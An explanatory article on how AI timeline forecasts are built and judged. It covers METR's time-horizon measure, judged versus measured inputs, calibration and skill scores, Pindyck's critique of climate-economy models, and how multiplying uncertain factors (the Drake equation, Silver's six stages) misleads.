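# Guesswork in AI timeline models: when a forecast says little more than its assumptions

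## How AI timeline models are built and where their numbers come from

An AI timeline model is a calculation that turns stated inputs into a date, or a probability for each date, at which AI will reach a defined milestone. The inputs might include how fast spending on computer chips is growing, the length of task that today's systems can finish, and the length they would have to finish before a company could do without its programmers. In an early example from 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growing speed of computers with an estimate of the brain's speed and forecast human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 Moravec had moved the date to 2040. The best-known recent examples are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020, the timelines model published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, and the AI Futures Model. The non-profit AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario,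 replaced its April model with the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025.

Convergence Analysis, a think tank that surveyed AI timeline forecasts in 2024, separates model-based predictions from judgement-based ones, which people make without an explicit calculation. The two categories overlap, because a calculation can consist largely of judgements written down as numbers.

### Milestones

Forecasters predict different milestones. Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI as AI capable enough to change society at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The definition concerns capability, so an unused system in a laboratory would qualify. The AI 2027 model had a narrower target, the superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms human engineers at the programming that AI research requires. Its successor forecasts the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines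 Update* (2026) defines a company as having one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Companies are unlikely to run that test, so whether the milestone has been reached will be partly a matter of opinion. By November 2026 the group had changed its main target again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is defined by applying the same test to a company's researchers (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

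Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It also asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The median for this similar-sounding event was more than 60 years later. Convergence Analysis suspects that the second question's label, "full automation of labour", made respondents think of adoption, although AI Impacts had told them to consider feasibility in both cases.

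### Parameters, ranges and simulated runs

A parameter is a number the modeller sets before the calculation runs, such as the time a trend takes to double. The functional form is the mathematical shape the modeller assumes for the trend. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same amount of time, while in superexponential growth each doubling takes less time, or less input, than the one before.

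Nobody knows the right value of most parameters, so modellers give ranges. The median of a forecast is the date with half the probability on either side. An 80% interval is the range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 10% chance that the value falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. The two ends can be at different distances from the median. In late 2025 Eli Lifland, who specialises in timelines at the AI Futures Project, put the median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032 and the 80% interval at mid-2027 to 2085, which extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it.

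Modellers often describe an uncertain parameter with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the parameter follows a bell curve. The parameter is then as likely to be below its median by more than a given factor as above it by more than that factor. If the median doubling time is 6 months, for example, a value below 3 months is as likely as one above 12. The distribution allows only positive values and has a long tail of high ones, which suits quantities like durations and costs.

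A Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges. The computer draws one value for each parameter, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these dates is the forecast. Suppose AI must improve by seven doublings, and the modeller gives the doubling time a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 3 to 12 months. The simulation returns a median of three and a half years and an 80% interval of about 21 months to 7 years. Running it ten thousand times makes the resulting curve smooth but adds no information about the doubling time.

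### Effective compute

One common choice for the quantity that doubles seven times is effective compute. "Compute" is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training AI. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland describes effective compute as the training compute of the leading AI multiplied by a factor for more efficient algorithms and data. If a developer uses ten times as many operations as before, and better methods make each operation worth three of the old ones, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

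Lifland prefers this scale to the calendar because the inputs to AI progress will not keep growing at a constant rate. Investment and chip production cannot expand indefinitely at their recent pace, which would slow progress per year, while AI that automates part of AI research would speed it up. A model on this scale has to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires and when developers will have it. The biological anchors report based its estimate of the requirement on comparisons with the human brain, while the AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizon, a measurement of what AI systems can do.

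### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about one second to 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes three seconds.

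They first timed people. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and each task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks the researchers had no such timing and estimated the length themselves. Then AI systems tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, for each AI, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

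$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When a task's length $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate $p$ as $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. If an AI's $h$ is two hours and its $\beta$ is 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes and its predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks is 20%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

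The 50% horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The pace has since picked up, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

Despite its name, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work unattended, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly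 a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Timeline models can rely more on the slope of this trend than on any single point on it. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks also shifts the horizons. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

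The measurement is even less precise for the strongest models, because they solve most of the tasks and leave too few failures to determine the curve. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that task suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new assessment, which according to Newsroom America adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

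A model that counts doublings of AI time horizons is adding up steps that differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equally hard for a machine. The refit showed that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

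Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Read as a 50% horizon, these rates suggest a few hours at most, in a year when the best models' horizons were becoming too long for METR's task suite to measure.

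### Three ways of combining inputs

However elaborate a timeline model looks, it mostly relies on a few simple operations. Many models divide a distance by a speed. The distance is the gap between present AI and the milestone, and the speed is the rate at which the gap closes:

Going from a 16-hour time horizon to a 2,000-hour one (a working year) takes about 7 doublings. At 3 doublings a year, the milestone is about 2.3 years away (7 ÷ 3).

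Others break the road to the milestone into successive events and multiply their probabilities, each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have happened:

Suppose there is an 80% chance that chip supply keeps growing until 2030 and, if it does, a 50% chance that AI can do a programmer's job by then. The probability of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Where modellers cannot choose between several hypotheses, they can give each a weight and take the average:

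A timeline model might give a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 if it needs little additional effective compute, and a 20% chance if it needs far more. With a weight of one half on each case, the probability of reaching the milestone by 2035 is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%.

The 55% in this made-up case is a weighted average of two views of how AI works and matches neither. It shifts by seven points for every ten points of weight the modeller moves from one view to the other. Published models nest these operations. A simulation may pick a growth curve according to its weight, then divide a distance by a speed along that curve, and repeat both steps thousands of times.

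### Measured inputs and judged inputs

Some of the numbers that go into these operations are measured, and others are judged. A measured input comes from a procedure that someone else could repeat and check, as ErnestScribbler did with METR's doubling time. A judged input rests mainly on the modeller's opinion. The time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers is a judged input, since no such AI was available to measure when the modellers chose the figure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

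A single revision can change both the inputs estimated from data and those set by judgment. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened the doubling time in response to data, and it cut the horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because recent models had been impressive. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

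Functional forms have the same two origins. Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview that the AI 2027 model put 45% weight on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on something slower. Lifland leaned towards superexponential growth but doubted that the data gave it much support and knew that others disagreed, so the two main options got equal weight. For the later model, Lifland considered how hard it would be for AI to get from one length of task to another, such as from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones compared with from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. Lifland then set the growth parameter to match those intuitions, with some allowance for the fit to past data.

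Many inputs combine measurement with judgment. Even the time horizon depends on 21 estimated task lengths and a choice of which tasks to include. The AI Futures Project has since switched to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, as its preferred guide to the Automated Coder. Its November 2026 forecast relies most heavily on a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI from these figures, which rest on some observation and a good deal of opinion. All of them now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

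When the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, it told readers that only some of the parameter values rest on empirical data and that the others are "intuitive guesses", which anyone who disagrees can change on the model's website. The simulation combines the measured values and the guesses into a single curve with a single median, so readers can't tell from the output alone how much of it comes from evidence.

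## What makes a forecast informative or uninformative

A forecast is informative if its output depends on evidence and it predicts better than a simple forecast used as a baseline. A median date or a smooth probability curve does not by itself show that a forecast meets either condition. Much of the vocabulary for judging forecasts comes from meteorology, where forecasters issue probabilities every day and soon learn what happened.

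### Sharpness, calibration, skill and dependence on evidence

Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is. An 80% interval of 2028 to 2031 is sharper than one of 2028 to 2060. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Skill is how much better a forecast predicts than a baseline forecast does. A forecast depends on evidence if different evidence would have changed it.

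Sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration also depends on what happens. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. They use a simulation to show why calibration alone is too weak a standard. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, from a bell curve centred on zero. It then drew the outcome from an equally wide bell curve centred on μ. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the second curve as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues the same wider curve, centred on zero, every time.

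The ideal forecaster, who looks at today's weather, and the climatological forecaster, who never does, were both well calibrated. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7%. Someone who checked only calibration could not have told the two apart, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, at 3.29 units wide compared with 4.65.

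Using the evidence isn't enough either, because a forecaster can misread it. Gneiting and colleagues also describe a forecaster who sees μ but gets its sign wrong, and so centres every forecast on −μ. These forecasts are as sharp as the ideal ones, change whenever μ does, and over the long run have the same overall distribution as the outcomes. They still predict worse than the climatological forecasts, which ignore μ.

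AI timelines are harder to check than weather forecasts because a milestone arrives only once, so there is no frequency to compare with a stated 30% chance of arrival by 2030. Analysts can check a forecaster's calibration on other questions, or a model's predictions of earlier events. Until the milestone's date is known, they can examine only the sharpness of the forecast itself and how much it depends on evidence.

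### Scoring a forecast against a baseline

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One proper rule is the logarithmic score, which Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, call ignorance:

$$\text{IGN} = -\log_2 f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. A probability of one half scores 1 bit, one quarter scores 2 bits, and lower scores are better. The score is the length of the message needed to tell someone who holds the forecast what happened, using the most efficient code for that forecast. A forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite score, so Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities.

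Skill is the difference between the baseline's score and the forecast's. If the baseline gave the actual outcome a probability of $b_j$, the skill score is

$$\text{skill} = \log_2 \frac{f_j}{b_j}$$

A positive average score over many forecasts means the forecaster beat the baseline. The score also translates into betting returns. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from the baseline, and a gambler spreads a whole stake over the outcomes in proportion to the forecast probabilities. The gambler's money then doubles for each bit the forecast scores above zero and halves for each bit below.

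Relative entropy looks similar but measures something else. Between a forecast $f$ and a baseline $b$ it is

$$D(f \,\|\, b) = \sum_i f_i \log_2 \frac{f_i}{b_i}$$

Anyone can calculate the average skill that forecasters would expect if their own probabilities were exactly right. The formula doesn't use outcomes, so the result is available on the day of publication. Forecasters can raise this expected skill just by being more confident, up to a ceiling set by the baseline. For example, if the baseline gives each of four outcomes 25%, the ceiling is 2 bits.

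Actual skill depends on the true probabilities, $p$. The expected skill is $D(p\,\|\,b) - D(p\,\|\,f)$, the baseline's distance from the truth minus the forecast's. A forecast can be far from the baseline and even further from the truth. A large relative entropy between the forecast and the baseline therefore shows that the forecaster disagrees with the baseline, but not whether the forecaster knows more.

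In a made-up example, two forecasters predict in which of the next four years AI will master each of 20 benchmarks. AI mastered past benchmarks at an even rate, so the baseline is 25% for each year. The narrow forecaster puts 85% on the first year and 5% on each of the others for every benchmark. The wide forecaster looks at recent progress on each benchmark, then puts 40% on each of two years and 10% on each of the other two. AI masters 5 of the 20 benchmarks in the first year, and 16 of the 20 in one of the two years the wide forecaster favoured for that benchmark.

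| | Narrow forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy from the baseline | 1.15 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Skill when a favoured year is right | +1.77 bits | +0.68 bits |
| Skill when it is wrong | −2.32 bits | −1.32 bits |
| Average skill over 20 benchmarks | −1.30 bits | +0.28 bits |

The narrow forecasts are four times as far from the baseline as the wide ones, and much worse than the baseline. They are also the same for all 20 benchmarks, so they contain no information about any particular one. If each forecaster had started with $100 and bet at the baseline's odds, the wide forecaster would have ended with about $4,700 and the narrow forecaster with less than a cent. Roulston and Smith call a forecast that is narrow but in the wrong place "worse than useless", because it can lead to worse decisions than the baseline would.

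Even a very wide interval can carry information. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder runs from mid-2027 to 2085. In late 2025, that left roughly a 10% chance of arrival within about 18 months. If the Automated Coder did arrive that early, the forecast would score 3.3 bits more than a baseline that gave it a 1% chance of doing so.

Widening a forecast can also be the right response to doubts about the model. For bell-shaped forecasts, Roulston and Smith show that the best variance is the true variance plus the square of the forecast's bias. If the true spread of possible dates has a standard deviation of 2 years and the model's central date is 4 years off, the best forecast around that date has a standard deviation of about 4.5 years. Nobody knows the bias in advance, but a modeller who suspects one has a reason to widen the interval.

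### Three tests before the milestone arrives

Nobody can yet check a timeline model's forecast against the milestone it predicts, so the practical test is to ask what would change the forecast and whether a simpler method would have produced the same one.

An informative forecast should change when its data changes enough to alter a sensible person's view. If time horizons had been doubling every 14 months instead of every four, a model supposedly based on them should give a much later date. If the date hardly moves, something other than the data is determining it. The AI 2027 timelines model had this problem, as its answer barely moved under large changes to its starting data. Small changes are a weaker test because one odd measurement should not have much effect on a model based on years of data.

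**One way to test a forecast is to change a judged input within its plausible range and see whether the conclusion still holds.** The number will nearly always change, so the test should be applied to the claim people want to draw from it. Suppose a model starts in December 2026 with a 16-hour time horizon that doubles every four months, and the milestone requires a horizon of one working year. Reaching it takes seven doublings, or 28 months, which gives April 2029. If the milestone requires 16 working years instead, it takes four more doublings and the date moves to August 2030. The claim that the milestone will arrive in the next five years holds under both requirements, but the claim that it will arrive before 2030 depends on the one-year requirement, so anyone making that claim has to defend that requirement.

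**Comparing a forecast with a baseline helps show how informative it is.** Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Gneiting and colleagues forecast wind speeds two hours ahead at a wind farm in the north-western United States. Their baseline started from the latest observed speed and added its own 19 most recent errors to get a spread. Its 90% intervals contained the outcome 89.2% of the time, against 88.4% for the most elaborate method they tested. This compares only calibration, so it doesn't settle which method had more skill, but it shows that we can't assume an elaborate method is better.

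AI milestones have no record of earlier arrivals to use as a baseline. Possible baselines include a straight extension of the time-horizon trend and a constant chance of arrival each year. Choosing between them also takes judgment, and beating a poor baseline is little evidence that a forecast is informative.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A model that only extends the time-horizon trend responds to data as it should, but it adds nothing to a baseline that extends the same trend. A model with many extra equations may differ from that baseline only because of its inputs set by judgment.

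### Pindyck's argument against climate-economy models

Economists have long argued about elaborate models with weakly supported inputs. Integrated assessment models link a model of the climate to a model of the economy. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, argued that these models are close to useless for that purpose. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, a working paper published in a journal in 2017, developed the case and answered some defences. The argument has six premises.

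1. **Neither theory nor data settles some of the inputs.** The chief example is the discount rate $R$, which converts future losses into present ones. In the simplest version $R = \delta + \eta g$, where $\delta$ is how much less society values welfare for each year that it lies in the future, $\eta$ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and $g$ is the growth of consumption per person. Economists disagree on whether $\delta$ and $\eta$ should come from market behaviour or from ethics.

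2. **These inputs largely determine the result.** William Nordhaus, who built one of the first such models, set $\delta$ at 1.5% and $\eta$ at 2. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, set them at about 0 and 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rates are 5.5% and 2%, and $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today at the first rate and $138 at the second. Nordhaus arrived at a social cost of carbon of about $11 and Stern at more than $200. Pindyck says that once people have chosen a discount rate they hardly need the model.

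3. **Modellers have invented a central equation.** In Nordhaus's DICE model, warming of $T$ degrees multiplies economic output by $1/(1+\pi_1 T+\pi_2 T^2)$. No theory gives this form. Modellers typically choose the two parameters so that 2°C of warming costs 1–2% of output and 3–4°C costs 2–4%, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus cited a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in support, but the panel had taken it from a survey of several such models. The formula will also return a figure for 7°C, although no data exist on what that much warming does to an economy.

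4. **Monte Carlo simulation doesn't repair the gap.** Modellers have to choose the probability distributions too. Pindyck once took three plausible distributions for future warming, gave them the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid it. Replacing the square in the damage equation with a cube changes the expected loss again.

5. **The models leave out what matters most.** For Pindyck, the main reason to cut emissions sharply is the possibility of a catastrophe, and equations fitted to moderate warming have nothing to offer on that.

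6. **Complexity makes the output look like knowledge.** A large computer model inspires trust even when its equations are guesses. Pindyck compares this with the "Limits to Growth" models of the 1970s, which forecast economic collapse as resources ran out, and which critics found to be little more than a few doubtful assumptions with growth rates attached.

The first four premises support the conclusion that the estimate mostly reflects the modeller's choices. The omission of catastrophes is a separate fault, which even a well-measured model could have. The last premise is about the people who read the results. Pindyck supports it with historical comparisons but doesn't measure how much readers trust such models.

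Official US estimates of the social cost of carbon show that running many simulations does little to resolve uncertainty about the discount rate. Metcalf and Stock (2017) explain in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* that a government working group ran three models on five scenarios with 10,000 draws each, or 150,000 runs per discount rate. In the group's 2016 update, the average cost of a ton emitted in 2020 was $12 at a rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%. Pindyck prefers to vary a few key parameters openly. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he calls this more informative and transparent than Monte Carlo simulation.

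### How defenders of the models reply

Metcalf and Stock accept much of this criticism. They don't expect the dispute over discount rates to end soon, and they note that about 35 years of research have hardly narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. But they argue that governments need a number anyway. A regulator who leaves the social cost of carbon out of a cost–benefit analysis has in effect set it at zero, which is certainly wrong. A US appeals court ruled against the national highway safety agency on this point in 2008.

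Metcalf and Stock also think the models can improve. Researchers are replacing invented damage equations with estimates from data. One such estimate combined property values, elevation maps and hurricane tracks to work out the cost of rising seas on the US East Coast. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, points out that the economy drives emissions, emissions drive the climate and the climate affects the economy, so somebody has to connect them. According to Metcalf and Stock, Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, blames the uncertainty mainly on gaps in scientific and economic knowledge, not on the models.

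Pindyck proposes instead asking experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophic outcomes and putting them into a very simple calculation. In an illustrative version, there is a 20% chance of losing 10% of output in 50 years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half, so the expected loss is 7.5%. Metcalf and Stock object that if such a panel may not use the models, its estimate will be hard to reproduce and will ignore relevant science. Organisers would probably also choose members for political balance. Pindyck does allow experts to draw on the models in forming their opinions, so the objection about excluding models applies only to a stricter version of the proposal. A stronger objection is that a panel that considered only catastrophes would leave out the damage from ordinary warming, which is also likely to be large, especially in poor countries.

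A regulator's need for a number is a reason to use some positive figure, but not to believe $42 rather than $12 or $62. Pindyck's simple calculation has the same problem, since its result still depends on the discount rate, as he acknowledges. But it relies on fewer guesses, and readers can see and argue about them.

### Which premises apply to AI timelines

The point about Monte Carlo simulation also applies to AI timeline models, because it is a matter of logic. They too contain inputs that no data settle, such as the time horizon required for the Automated Coder. Whether those inputs largely determine the result varies by model, so each model has to be checked.

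Timeline models have a partial counterpart to the invented damage equation. Modellers can at least fit their growth curves to measured time horizons, and the recent trend is much better documented than the economic effects of 5°C of warming. But they then extend the curves far beyond the measurements. A working year is about 125 times as long as the 16 hours at which measurements on METR's earlier task suite stop being reliable. Curves that agree over the measured range can disagree widely at a working year, just as damage equations based on the square and the cube of temperature diverge at high temperatures.

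The discount rate in climate-economy models has no close equivalent in AI timeline models. It is partly an ethical choice, so no observation could prove Nordhaus or Stern right. The date of an AI milestone is a factual matter, despite some vagueness in the definition, and evidence about it arrives quickly. If a model implies that time horizons will double every four months, a year is enough to see whether it is going wrong, whereas economists will wait decades to learn what 4°C of warming costs. A badly founded timeline model is therefore easier to correct than a badly founded climate-economy one, provided that it includes specific near-term predictions.

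Pindyck's complaint about catastrophes has little force here because it concerns the cost of an outcome, which a timeline model doesn't estimate. Whether his charge of false authority applies depends on how modellers present their work. The AI Futures Project warns readers about its guesses, which is the candour Pindyck asks for, but people who see only the median date in a headline will miss the warning.

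The reply that people need a number is weaker for AI, since few decisions require an exact date the way a carbon tax requires a rate. Still, a government that makes no plans for advanced AI is also acting on a forecast that it won't arrive soon. The better defence of timeline models is that without them, people would have to rely on expert opinion, which rests on many of the same guesses. A critic can change a guess in a published model and see how far the date moves, but can't do that with an opinion whose reasons nobody has written down.

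## Chaining guesses: multiplied quantities and multiplied probabilities

Writing guesses down as separate inputs lets critics inspect them, but the result then depends on how the guesses are combined. Many timeline models multiply them. The guesses may be quantities, such as the number of operations an AI needs for an hour of work, or probabilities, such as the chance that chip production keeps growing. Doubt about each quantity makes the answer less precise, but doubt about whether each event will happen can make the answer look more certain, because ten middling probabilities multiply to a number close to zero, which amounts to a confident forecast that the events won't all happen.

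### How uncertainty grows in a product

Suppose a modeller estimates the effective compute a milestone requires by multiplying $n$ factors, $Y = X_1 X_2 \cdots X_n$, and gives each factor a lognormal distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log Y = \log X_1 + \log X_2 + \dots + \log X_n$$

Each term on the right follows a bell curve. If they all have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, and their errors are independent, the variances add up to $n\sigma^2$, so $\log Y$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The product's 80% interval is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as wide as a single factor's on the logarithmic scale. In the original units, if the top of each factor's interval is $k$ times the bottom, the top of the product's interval is $k^{\sqrt{n}}$ times the bottom. With six factors and $k = 10$, that ratio is $10^{2.45}$, or about 280.

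The square root depends on independence. If one mistaken belief inflates all six factors in the same proportion, the standard deviations add up instead of the variances, and the product's interval spans $k^n$, which is a million. Most real cases lie somewhere between. When every pair of factors has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of $\log Y$ is

$$n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

With six factors and a correlation of only 0.3, the span is about 7,500. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws each input separately sets the correlation $\rho$ to zero, even if the modeller never considered whether the inputs were correlated.

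Factors are seldom equally uncertain, and the widest one tends to account for most of the product's uncertainty. If five factors each span a factor of 3 and a sixth spans a factor of 1,000, their product spans a factor of about 1,500. Measuring the five narrow factors perfectly would only reduce that to 1,000. Nearly all of a model's uncertainty can therefore come from one guess, even when many of its other inputs are carefully measured.

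Forecast dates are less uncertain than the quantities behind them. If effective compute doubles every six months, a factor of 280 amounts to about eight doublings, or four years, and a factor of a million to about twenty doublings, or ten years. Steady exponential growth turns an enormous range of requirements into a tolerable range of dates, so a timeline model can be useful even when nobody knows the requirement well. But that range of dates is only as reliable as the assumed growth rate. If the doubling time were a year, the four years would become eight.

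### Single best guesses and the Drake equation

A modeller who multiplies six best guesses gets one number, and the spread disappears from view. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed how badly this can mislead. Their subject was the Drake equation, which estimates the number $N$ of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

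The first three factors are the yearly rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of habitable planets per system. The next three are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable. The last factor, $L$, is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Astronomers have usually used a single figure for each factor, and 64% of the published estimates of $N$ are above 100. Since nobody has detected another civilisation, the physicist Enrico Fermi's question, "Where are they?", looks like a paradox.

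Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. A best guess of 0.1 for each gives a product of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty one is $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The expected number of civilisations is 100 either way, but some draws contain several low factors, which make the product so small that an empty galaxy is unsurprising.

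They then did the real calculation in two ways. In one, they randomly recombined published estimates of each factor. In the other, they set their own range for each factor based on the state of the science.

| | Recombined published estimates | Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $N$ | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of $N$ | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that $N$ is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
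| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The distribution has a mean of 27 million civilisations but still gives a better-than-even chance that we are alone in the galaxy, because a few enormous values pull up the mean. The same gap between mean and median appears in any long product of lognormal factors. For the six factors that each span a factor of 10, the mean is about 11 times the median, so "the best guess" is ambiguous unless the modeller says which of the two it is.

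The second column also relies on guesswork. Its pessimistic result comes mostly from the rate at which life originates, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as uncertain by a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, they still get a 41% chance that $N$ is below 1. The conclusion is therefore robust to the other six factors but depends heavily on their judgment of that standard deviation. Someone who thought biologists knew the rate to within a factor of a thousand would find an empty galaxy much less likely. Sandberg and colleagues also treat the factors as independent, though they tested two ways in which events in space might link them and found a modest effect.

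Using single numbers in a timeline model can lead forecasters to rule out events that have a real chance of happening. Suppose the best guess is that a milestone requires ten times as much effective compute as developers will have by 2030. A forecast based on single numbers would be that developers won't have enough by then. But if the requirement is a product of the six independent factors above, there is a 15% chance that they will.

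### When splitting an estimate helps

Splitting a quantity into factors can still be useful. If the errors are independent, some guesses will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. This is why multiplying the six guesses gives a 280-fold range rather than a million-fold one.

Whether splitting an estimate into factors helps depends on how uncertain the modeller's direct guess would have been. Suppose a direct guess at the requirement spans a 1,000-fold range. Six factors with independent errors give a narrower range if each spans less than about 17-fold, which is easy to achieve for familiar quantities. If the errors are fully correlated, each factor has to span less than about 3.2-fold. Splitting is therefore most useful when there is separate evidence for each factor, and achieves little when all six estimates come from the same hunch.

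Overconfidence about individual factors compounds when they are multiplied. If a modeller gives every factor a span of 10 when it should be 30, the product's span will be 280 instead of more than 4,000. Making each span three times too narrow makes the product's span about fifteen times too narrow, and nothing in the output shows the error.

### Silver's six stages

Chains of probabilities go wrong in another way. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver said Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver assumed a 50% chance of surviving each stage, according to an extract in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages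 of doom* (2015), and $0.5^6$ is about 1.6%.

Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't discredit the forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital uses a better test, which compares the forecast with prediction markets partway through the race. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages, so Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put it at 75%. Silver had misjudged how likely Trump would be to pass the remaining stages if he got that far.

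Silver had been raising his original figure for months. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his estimates as 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December, and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by then, and the original arithmetic would have given at most 6%. In May 2016 Silver conceded that 2% or 5% had been too low, but said that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", according to the MetaFilter post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016).

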